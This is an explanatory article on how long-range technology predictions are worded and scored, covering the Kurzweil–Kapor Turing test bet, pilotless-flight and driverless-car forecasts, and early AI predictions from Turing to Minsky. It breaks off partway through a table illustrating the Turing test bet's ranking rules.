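# Long-range technology predictions and their results: the Turing test, driverless cars and pilotless passenger flight

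## What a dated technology prediction is and how it is judged

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The same year Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, bet Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google, that airline passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. Neither deadline has passed as of December 2026, but there is already considerable evidence about who is likely to win.

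Both bets are based on long-dated predictions, which are claims that a stated event will or will not happen by a date at least ten years away. People have made such claims about thinking machines, driverless vehicles and automatic airliners since the 1930s, mostly in articles, speeches and interviews, where nobody had to agree beforehand on what would count as right. Judging a prediction fairly requires a date, an event and resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether it came true.

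### Dates and resolution criteria

A prediction that something will happen cannot be proved wrong unless it has a date. James Albaugh, then head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, said in 2011: "A pilotless airliner is going to come; it's just a question of when" (Uniting Aviation, *The future of flight*). However many more years airliners fly with pilots, his prediction could still come true. A prediction with a date can fail on timing alone. In 1600 the astronomer Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days. He lost because his calculations, though correct, took five years, according to Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) in *Wanna Bet?*, the *Wired* magazine feature that announced the Kurzweil and Mundie bets.

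A prediction needs to define the event as carefully as the date. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count, and they would come months apart. In 2016, people bet money on whether a restaurant would soon "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because "regularly", "sell" and even "restaurant" were open to argument. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* records that an arbiter had to settle the bet.

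Forecasting organisations have developed practices to prevent this. Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts from the public. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check, named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively how the question will resolve. Metaculus also warns against phrases like "in the next 100 years", because someone reading the question ten years later may not know when the hundred years began. The Long Bets Foundation, which took on the two 2002 bets, helps bettors word their terms, allows only a win or a loss, and adjudicates if the two sides cannot agree on the result.

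### Stages of arrival

Much of the trouble over wording comes from the fact that a technology arrives in stages. Four of them matter for machines that carry people:

- **Demonstration:** the thing works, at least once, in front of witnesses.
- **Regulatory approval:** an authority permits its use.
- **Paid public service:** any member of the public can buy it.
- **Routine use:** it has become an ordinary choice for large numbers of people.

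Zoox, an Amazon company whose taxis have no steering wheel or pedals, shows how far apart these can be even within one city. In August 2025 Nevada's transport regulator told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox could give free rides but did not yet have approval for a commercial service. The company opened to the public in Las Vegas that September, offering free rides between a handful of fixed stops. It had planned to start charging by the end of the year, but by the launch it no longer stood by that date (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*). Zoox received federal approval to charge on 30 July 2026 (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*). Nevada amended its own permit the same month, and Zoox took its first fares on 10 August (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*).

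Someone who had predicted "Zoox taxis in Las Vegas by the end of 2025" would therefore have been right or wrong depending on a single word:

| Wording of the claim | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "demonstrated" (passengers have ridden with no driver) | True | True |
| "available" (the public can ride) | True | True |
| "commercially available" (the public can buy a ride) | False | True |
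| "routinely used" | False | Depends on the threshold |

The last cell has no firm answer because the prediction doesn't put a number on "routinely." Zoox was running about 50 cars on the Las Vegas Strip in August 2026, in a city that had 38.5 million visitors the year before. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Zoox had carried nearly a million riders in total across four cities, while Waymo was logging about 500,000 trips a week across eleven. A person could reasonably call driverless taxis routine based on Waymo's numbers but not on Zoox's. The Mundie–Schmidt bet also uses the word "routinely."

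Reaching one stage does not guarantee the next. In 2026, Tesla asked Nevada for permits for 5,000 robotaxis and received interim permits for ten, but by mid-August it had not announced a date for its first ride, as Gioino noted. In Austin, Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025, but only people it had invited. Traders on a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, had bet on a launch by the end of that month. The market's terms required a service open to all Austin residents, so the invitation-only rides did not count. With hours left, the share price implied a 2% chance, Fortune (2025) reported. One account had bought 420,000 shares in a launch at about 12 cents each, for a total of some $50,000.

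### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how sure its author was, but a probability forecast does. In late 2025, for example, forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) and Mundie's side a 2.5% chance on Metaculus' *Longbets series* (2020). These probabilities depend heavily on wording. On another market, *Will Artificial Intelligence pilot an aircraft with human passengers completely autonomously*, traders put a 69% chance on at least one such flight before 2030, commercial or not. Different crowds made the two aviation forecasts, so they are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap is surely because Mundie's side needs pilotless flights to be routine, while the market needs only one.

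Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. With 20 resolved questions at 70%, the standard error of the observed share is about ten percentage points, enough to make a 70% forecaster look like a 60% one. Halving that error takes four times as many questions, or 80. Few people make 80 long-range predictions in a lifetime, and even fewer live to see them resolved.

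The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average of the squared gaps between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 60% and 20% to two events that do not, the squared gaps are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, and the score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.137. Most of that comes from the 60% forecast, but the score is still better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to everything.

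In April 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance to self-driving ride services operating in ten US cities by July 2023, and made about a dozen bets at even odds. Fewer than ten cities had such services by then, so the squared gap was 0.36. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) wrote that 30–40% would have been a better estimate from the 2016 evidence, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, far better than the 0.12 for a forecast of 35%. Christiano may still be right, because a single outcome cannot show which probability was most reasonable.

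A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 20 turn out yes. The first says 20% every time, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.16. The second says 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 come true, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 come true. The second is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07, by identifying which events are more likely.

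### Base rates and reference classes

The person who says 20% every time is using a base rate, the share of comparable past predictions or events that turned out a given way. People who know a subject well often skip this starting point. It is difficult to decide which past cases are comparable, and the base rate can change with the set chosen, called the reference class. Suppose 8 of 40 old technology predictions came true on time, a base rate of 20%. If 10 of the 40 concerned vehicles and only one of those came true, the rate for vehicles is 10%. The narrower class looks more like the case at hand, but it is so small that one more success would have doubled the rate.

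Christiano's bets involve two rough base rates that conflict. The 2016 forecast relied on the idea that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limits. Looking back, Christiano gave more weight to the tendency of things to take longer than expected and to the doubts of people in the industry. Many cases support each generalisation, so choosing between them requires a count of past predictions, and the reliability of that count depends on the quality of the list used.

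### How a track record misleads

Lists of old predictions usually begin with the ones somebody remembers. Baer and colleagues observed that people tend to remember only the few forecasts that proved correct, because the forecasters want the credit. Sceptics also remember spectacular failures that support their case. In Ask the Pilot's *Two Pilots, One Pilot, No Pilots* (2023), an airline pilot recalls a professor who said on television, fourteen years earlier, that pilotless commercial planes would be running within ten years. These remembered successes and failures give no base rate, because nobody knows how many other predictions were forgotten. Written registers are better where they survive. Staff at Bell Labs kept a book of wagers for decades, but it disappeared in 1990 and there was no copy. Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center still had theirs in 2002, with about 60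 bets going back to 1985.

Vague wording makes a prediction harder to score. When Christiano conceded in July 2023, a reader with access to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, listed up to eight cities where the company was operating or had plans, and another reader asked whether they counted. A third pointed out that riders in San Francisco had to get through a waiting list, and that Cruise served many of them only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. in half the city. Depending on the reader, the count was one city or several. The difference did not affect a bet on ten cities, but it would have decided a bet on five. Over a whole list of predictions, the effect is large. If 6 of 20 predictions are plainly true, 8 plainly false and 6 arguable, a generous judge reports 60% accuracy and a strict one 30%.

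Predictions that are not yet due can make a success rate look too high, because a prediction that something will happen can come true early but cannot fail until its deadline passes. Kurzweil, for example, can win his bet with Kapor on any day before the end of 2029, but he cannot lose it until the year is over. Suppose that three of ten events predicted to happen by 2030 have happened by 2026. Counting only the settled cases gives a success rate of 100%, but the final rate could be anything from 30% to 100%. Average delays are also misleading, because they leave out milestones that have not yet arrived, which tend to be the latest of all. Dropping every prediction that is not yet due removes the bias towards early successes, but it also discards the most recent forecasts, which may matter most if the pace of a field has changed.

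### The Turing test, driving levels and pilotless flight

The mathematician Alan Turing described his test in 1950, along with a forecast. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a human foil, a person who tries to be recognised as human, and then says which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick it out. Kurzweil (2002) points out in *A wager on the Turing test* that Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge and the foils should be. Five minutes with a passer-by and two hours with a specialist are very different tests, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules.

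Predictions about cars are usually judged against SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend on who does the driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. Up to Level 2, a person drives with assistance. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must respond when it requests help. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. Levels 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have a $10,000 bet on whether Level 5 cars will be commercially available in major US cities by 1 January 2030, with Carmack saying yes.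 The terms, set out in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, require the car to perform all driving tasks under all conditions except disasters and emergencies. A taxi that works throughout the ten largest cities but cannot leave them is still Level 4, and on a strict reading it would not win Carmack the bet.

Aviation has no equally familiar scale. In automatic flight, the aircraft's systems fly the plane while pilots on board set them up and monitor them. Mundie and Schmidt agreed in 2002 that planes could already take off, cruise and land this way, but disagreed about whether the pilot could be removed. Single-pilot flight keeps one pilot at the controls instead of two. A 2024 commentary in Fortune that opposes taking pilots off the flight deck names Airbus and Dassault as manufacturers working on single-pilot designs.

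Pilotless flight means any flight with no pilot on board, whether or not someone supervises from the ground. It includes remotely supervised flight, in which nobody on board can fly the aircraft and a person on the ground monitors it and may step in, much as crews already did with the military drones over Afghanistan that Mundie cited. An airliner with a single pilot is not pilotless, nor is an automated aircraft with a safety pilot, a person on board who can take over but is meant not to.

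## 1939 to 1975: first forecasts of thinking machines, driverless roads and automatic airliners

### Driverless roads

For General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair, the industrial designer Norman Bel Geddes built an enormous scale model of the United States as it might look in 1960. Visitors in moving chairs looked down on motorways where automatic radio control kept the cars a safe distance apart. In his book *Magic Motorways* (1940), Bel Geddes reasoned that because human drivers make mistakes, the cars and highways of 1960 would contain devices to correct them.

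The roads arrived roughly on schedule. Congress funded the interstate highway network in 1956, and by 1960 Americans could drive long distances on roads much like those in the 1939 model, but they still did all the driving. General Motors had already moved the date for automatic driving to 1976. In its 1956 promotional film *Key to the Future*, a family in that year hands its car over to automatic control on a motorway. The new forecast was for 20 years ahead, almost as far as the 21 years forecast in 1939.

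Engineers at the electronics company RCA steered a model car along a wire in 1953, and in 1957 they tested detector circuits under a short strip of public highway near Lincoln, Nebraska. General Motors ran a full-sized car on a test track in 1958. A cable beneath the track carried an alternating current, and two coils at the front of the car picked up the cable's magnetic field. If the car drifted left, the right-hand coil came closer to the cable and received a stronger signal, so the steering turned right.

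The cars could steer themselves only on roads with buried cables. Drivers had little reason to buy the equipment until thousands of miles of road had cables, and highway departments had little reason to lay them until many drivers had the equipment. In 1976, no American family could travel in a self-steering car as the family in the film did.

### Automatic airliners

Automatic flight had an earlier and more impressive demonstration. In September 1947 a C-54, a four-engined US Air Force transport plane, flew from Newfoundland to Brize Norton in England without anyone touching the controls. The crew set a programme before departure, and the autopilot, guided by radio signals, handled the take-off, crossing and landing. The flight was automatic but not pilotless, because there were pilots on board who could have taken over at any moment. The New York Times called the aircraft a "robot-piloted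 plane", which suggested that it did not need them.

In June 1965, nearly eighteen years after that landing, a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. British engineers had worked on automatic landing since the 1940s because fog often closed the country's airports. Their equipment followed one radio beam for direction and another for the angle of descent, then used a radio altimeter to level the aircraft out close to the ground.

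Much of the delay came from the standard of proof. British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause a fatal accident no more than once in ten million landings. Nobody could show that by testing alone, since being 95% sure would require about thirty million landings without such an accident. The Trident's designers instead fitted three autopilot channels in parallel, so that two could override a faulty third. The system was meant to help pilots land in fog, and the Trident still carried a full crew. Pilots still fly every airliner in 2026, though most of what the C-54 did by itself has been routine for decades.

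### Turing's two forecasts

The best-known early forecast about thinking machines came from Turing (1950), whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the test that now bears his name. No computer could hold a conversation at the time. Turing predicted that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would do so well in the test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this threshold even if interrogators identified it correctly more often than not.

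Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no criteria for judging whether this had come true, and in 2000 people still disagreed about whether machines could think.

Turing based the first forecast partly on numbers. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that most of the brain's storage was used for visual memories, and concluded that 10⁹ bits would be enough for the game. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, so his machine would need about 6,000 times as much storage. Speed was no obstacle, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

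The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. The arithmetic is correct, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. But the calculation takes the fifty years as given and solves for the number of workers, so it shows only that the date was not absurd. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

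Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. The logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing, said that the paper was intended more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

The hardware estimate was good. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer had about that much working memory in 2000. But no computer of any size had met the conversational threshold by then. Machines first met it between 2014 and 2024, depending on which test one accepts.

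Two years after the paper, Turing predicted a much longer wait in a BBC radio debate, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying it would take at least a hundred years. He may have changed his mind, but both forecasts can be true, because a machine that fools an average person three times in ten after five minutes is much easier to build than one that can stand up to any line of questioning.

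In 1952, Turing predicted that no machine would pass an unrestricted test before 2052. The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet are about as close to such a test as anyone has written down, and forecasters on Metaculus favour Kurzweil to win. If they are right, Turing was too pessimistic about the unrestricted test, though too optimistic about the easier one.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

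Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had working programs. In January 1956 Simon announced the invention of a thinking machine to a class at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (Stewart, 1994, *OMNI Interview*). The following year he gave an after-dinner address, written with Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America. They published it a few months later as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

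The address distinguished well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, which people solve by judgment. Simon and Newell believed that computers could now begin to tackle ill-structured problems using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. They warned that successful examples were "still very few", but based four predictions for the next ten years on them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the address.

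| Prediction, due November 1967 | Evidence Simon and Newell had in 1957 | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Several computers knew the rudiments of chess, and one played fair checkers | False |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Their own program found proofs in logic | Arguable |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer in Illinois composed counterpoint, and "a competent judge" found it interesting | Arguable |
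| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | They were using their logic program to predict how people solve problems | False |

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The wait was forty years instead of ten, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was 4. Simon was pleased by the result but disappointed by the method. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, whereas the 1957 prediction was based on progress in heuristics.

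The theorem forecast is harder to judge. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk record in *History of Interactive Theorem* that a program called SAM V helped to prove an open conjecture in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, in 1966. That was within the deadline, but SAM stood for semi-automated mathematics and a person guided the program, so it is doubtful whether the computer "discovered" anything. The result, known as SAM's Lemma, was also not obviously important. A clear success came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, without such guidance. If the forecast came true only then, the ratio is 3.9, almost the same as for chess.

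Nobody can settle the music prediction, because Simon and Newell did not specify which critics, or how many. The psychology prediction was wrong because it covered "most" theories. Psychologists did borrow many ideas from computing, but most of their theories in 1967 were not programs or descriptions of programs. Simon and Newell got between zero and two of their four predictions right, depending on how strictly one judges them.

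The language of the address drew immediate complaints. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms. Simon still defended his predictions in 1998, when a computer scientist asked him for the source of the one about chess. He replied that all four were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) preserves the exchange.

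### Machines that can do any human work

Simon went further in 1960, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the prediction in a work from that year. Many books give the date of a reprint, 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985 but does not change the result.

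Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with general human intelligence, because the same passage says that people would keep their comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing services face to face. This is weak evidence, because a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is even greater in other jobs. Simon explicitly separated what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". His technological claim was plainly false in 1980, but his economic prediction that people would keep manual work in rough surroundings has proved far more accurate.

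In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or sometime between 1972 and 1989, provided it happened within a century at all. In 1970 Good estimated that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. The central date had moved from 20 years away to 24, partly because the target was more demanding.

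Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave looser deadlines. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell in the 1990s. Computers at that time played excellent chess but could not understand a children's story, so the prediction failed.

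A third, more notorious forecast is attributed to Minsky but probably isn't his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser collected reasons to believe the denial. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but one of its builders said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Minsky later claimed to have believed at the time that success would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. It is safest to leave the Life quotation out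 of any count of failed predictions.

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky are easy to quote because they named dates, but most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and some prominent people openly doubted the field. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, listed things that computers did badly. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, objected that Pierce's picture was static and described machines that were already going out of date. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Since the bet had no deadline, Pierce reasonably asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

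Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a more technical reason for caution at the same panel. A computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, but nobody could describe the brain that way. Shannon expected the necessary hardware within about a decade but gave no date for the missing design, which might be for a quite different kind of computer.

The earliest known survey of the field suggests that many researchers shared the doubters' view. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. In Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. In AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost nobody expected success in under 20 years, and the rest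 were split roughly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The two readings probably differ because the poll seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected success in 30 years would have had to round up or down.

The group that expected computers to reach adult human intelligence in 20 years was wrong by 1992. Those who expected it in 50 years had until 2022, and few people would claim it had happened by then, so the most pessimistic group did best. Michie treated the poll only as a measure of opinion and wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis.

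Public forecasts from this period were much more optimistic than Michie's poll, whose median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examined a collection of published statements in which the median prediction put AI 30 years away. All six statements from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The sample is small, and whoever compiled it may have found the boldest claims first. Still, the contrast with the poll is a good reason not to treat Simon and Minsky as representative of their colleagues.

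### Why the dates were too early

The obvious explanation for these forecasts is that people saw a machine work once and assumed routine use was near. This fits Simon, who had a program that proved theorems and expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and the newspaper that called the C-54 "robot-piloted". In 1982 a writer in Fortune used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating success with a simple system as the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

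Michie explained why the next steps are so much harder. The Apollo spacecraft's computer helped take astronauts to the Moon and back without ever having to make a plan, because programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. Michie compared this with a trip to the tobacconist, where the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked or the weather may be wet, and nobody can list everything that might happen on the way. A flight across the Atlantic resembles the Moon mission until something goes wrong, and General Motors' test track was a road kept free of unexpected events. Success on a routine flight or a test track was therefore weak evidence that a machine could handle an emergency in the air or a city street.

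Turing's forecast fits the explanation. Turing had no demonstration to be excited by and chose fifty years, while Simon and Newell chose ten. Turing's forecast was also proportionally less wrong. If machines met the threshold between 2014 and 2024, the actual wait was 1.3 to 1.5 times the predicted one, compared with about 4 times for chess. However, one forecaster is weak evidence, and the five-minute test was a modest target.

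Seeing a machine work may have made some forecasters overconfident, but others were overconfident without seeing one. Bel Geddes's Futurama opened before anyone had built an automatic highway, yet its date was only 21 years away. Good had no artificial brain as evidence and also settled on about twenty years. Demonstrations also did not always lead to earlier predicted dates. The computer scientists in Michie's poll had seen more than fifteen years of them, along with the failure of well-funded machine translation projects, and their median answer was fifty years, the same as Turing's in 1950.

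## 1976 to 2002: contests, trend curves and two public bets

### The Loebner Prize

The first public contest based on Turing's test took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded a yearly prize for the most human-like program and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first one to pass the full test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event from a referee's point of view. The organisers knew that no program of the time could survive free questioning, so they gave each program or human foil a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it without "trickery or guile". The judges and foils were members of the public who had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computing.

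Equipment failure on the day left six programs and only two human foils. Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won. It often repeated a judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA, a program written in 1965, had done. Five of the ten judges thought Weintraub's program was a person. Three thought one of the foils, a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare, was a computer.

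Turing's forecast required a machine to fool at least three interrogators in ten. Weintraub's program did so nine years early, but in a contest that restricted what judges could ask, whereas Turing allowed any question. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times. Both methods would have broken the contest's rules. The topic also protected the program, because a judge could take a nonsensical reply for whimsy. Shieber compared this with PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell its transcripts from those of real patients, whose answers also often wandered off the point. Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result.

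The organisers lifted the limits on conversation in 1995, and Weintraub won for the fourth time in five years. In 2008 the best program fooled three of twelve judges in five-minute conversations, just short of Turing's threshold. Nobody had won the $100,000 when the contest ended after 2019.

### The argument from computing power

The programs in these contests improved slowly, but computers were getting faster at a steady rate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used that trend to predict when machines would be as powerful as the brain. In his 1998 paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he started with the retina, which was understood well enough to compare with a computer program. He estimated that it detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching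 the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec extended the trend in prices and expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s.

Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing speed from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020.

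Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows 200-fold in 11 to 12 years, so even an error that large about the brain moves the predicted date by only about a decade. This tolerance for error is much of the argument's appeal. The hardware forecasts were also good. The fastest supercomputer had passed Kurzweil's figure by 2013, and a graphics card costing under $2,000 came close to Moravec's in 2022.

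A faster computer still needs a program before it can hold a conversation. Turing had forecast computer memory well but misjudged what programs would do with it. Moravec answered that AI programs tended to improve as quickly as researchers got better machines, which suggested that weak hardware had been holding the programs back. This made the date plausible but did not explain how anyone would write the program. Kurzweil agreed that software was the harder half of the problem. He tried to find a trend for it as well, and that attempt became his side of a bet.

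### Kapor against Kurzweil

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002 as a project of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Kelly had already bet $1,000 against a writer who expected civilisation to collapse by 2020. According to the foundation's history of the project, American law treats a bet as gambling if the winner keeps the money, so Long Bets gives the winnings to a charity the winner chooses.

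The first bet on the Long Bets register is Kapor's prediction that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and Kurzweil each put up $10,000. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded. If he loses, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Both men explain their reasons at length in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002).

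Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing would outlast the microchip. Chips were the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators, and a new technology had taken over each time the previous one approached its limits. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how each part operates and then copying it. Researchers had done this for two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and scanners were improving exponentially. He expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, though none exist in 2026. He thought scientists would understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers "well within thirty years".

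A small start is consistent with a forecast of exponential growth. If "several hundred" regions means 300, two dozen is 8% of them, and fewer than four doublings would complete the work. Kurzweil noted that the Human Genome Project had sequenced most of the genome in its last year. But stretches of DNA are about equally easy to sequence, whereas scientists may have started with the brain regions that were easiest to understand.

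Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple. Without repetitions, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. He attributed the rest of the brain's complexity to experience, so engineers could build a simple design and educate it. A machine could learn much faster than a child by reading all of human literature and millions of websites. This is Turing's proposal for a child machine, with better estimates. The argument shows that a short design exists, but finding one can still take a very long time.

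Kapor thought that a machine would lack human experience. People have bodies, depend on their surroundings, feel emotions and are conscious, and they talk about all of this in countless ways. Most of what they know about it is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words, so a machine that learned from books would miss it. A smart judge could expose the machine by asking about it. Kapor accepted that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

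Kapor had two further objections. People had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to go out of date too. He also pointed to AI's history of over-optimism, including the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules. Investors funded companies that promised to match human experts, and many of those companies failed. This last objection relies on how often earlier predictions about AI had failed, so one can accept it without sharing any of Kapor's views about the mind.

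Kurzweil replied that emotion was the heart of the test and the most complex thing people do, but that a copy of the brain could do it because emotion is something the brain does. He argued that a simulated body would be enough to give a machine the experience of having a body. On consciousness, he said that the test measures performance and that a judge can't check for anything else.

Neither Kurzweil's nor Kapor's account of how machines would learn to talk has held up well. Kurzweil expected engineers to use brain scans to build a machine that worked like a brain, which would then learn by reading. The chatbots of the 2020s did learn mainly from written text, but they owe little to brain scans. Kapor thought written text could never be enough. He could still be right that a determined judge would find the gaps, and the two men wrote their rules to give the judge time to look.

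### The rules of the Turing test bet

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone who will, and those two members choose a third with a "middle ground" position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.

In each trial, every judge exchanges text messages with the computer and the three foils for two hours each, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. Each conversation is 24 times as long as the one in Turing's forecast. The candidates may invent their life stories, which helps the computer because an honest answer about its childhood would reveal that it is a machine. Kurzweil still considered the need to invent a history a handicap for the machine, since few people can keep up a convincing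 false one for long.

The computer then has to pass two tests:

1. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or a machine. At least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking matters because a generous judge could call all four candidates human. In the following invented trial, judges A and B call the computer human and judge C calls it a machine, so it passes the first test:

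| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
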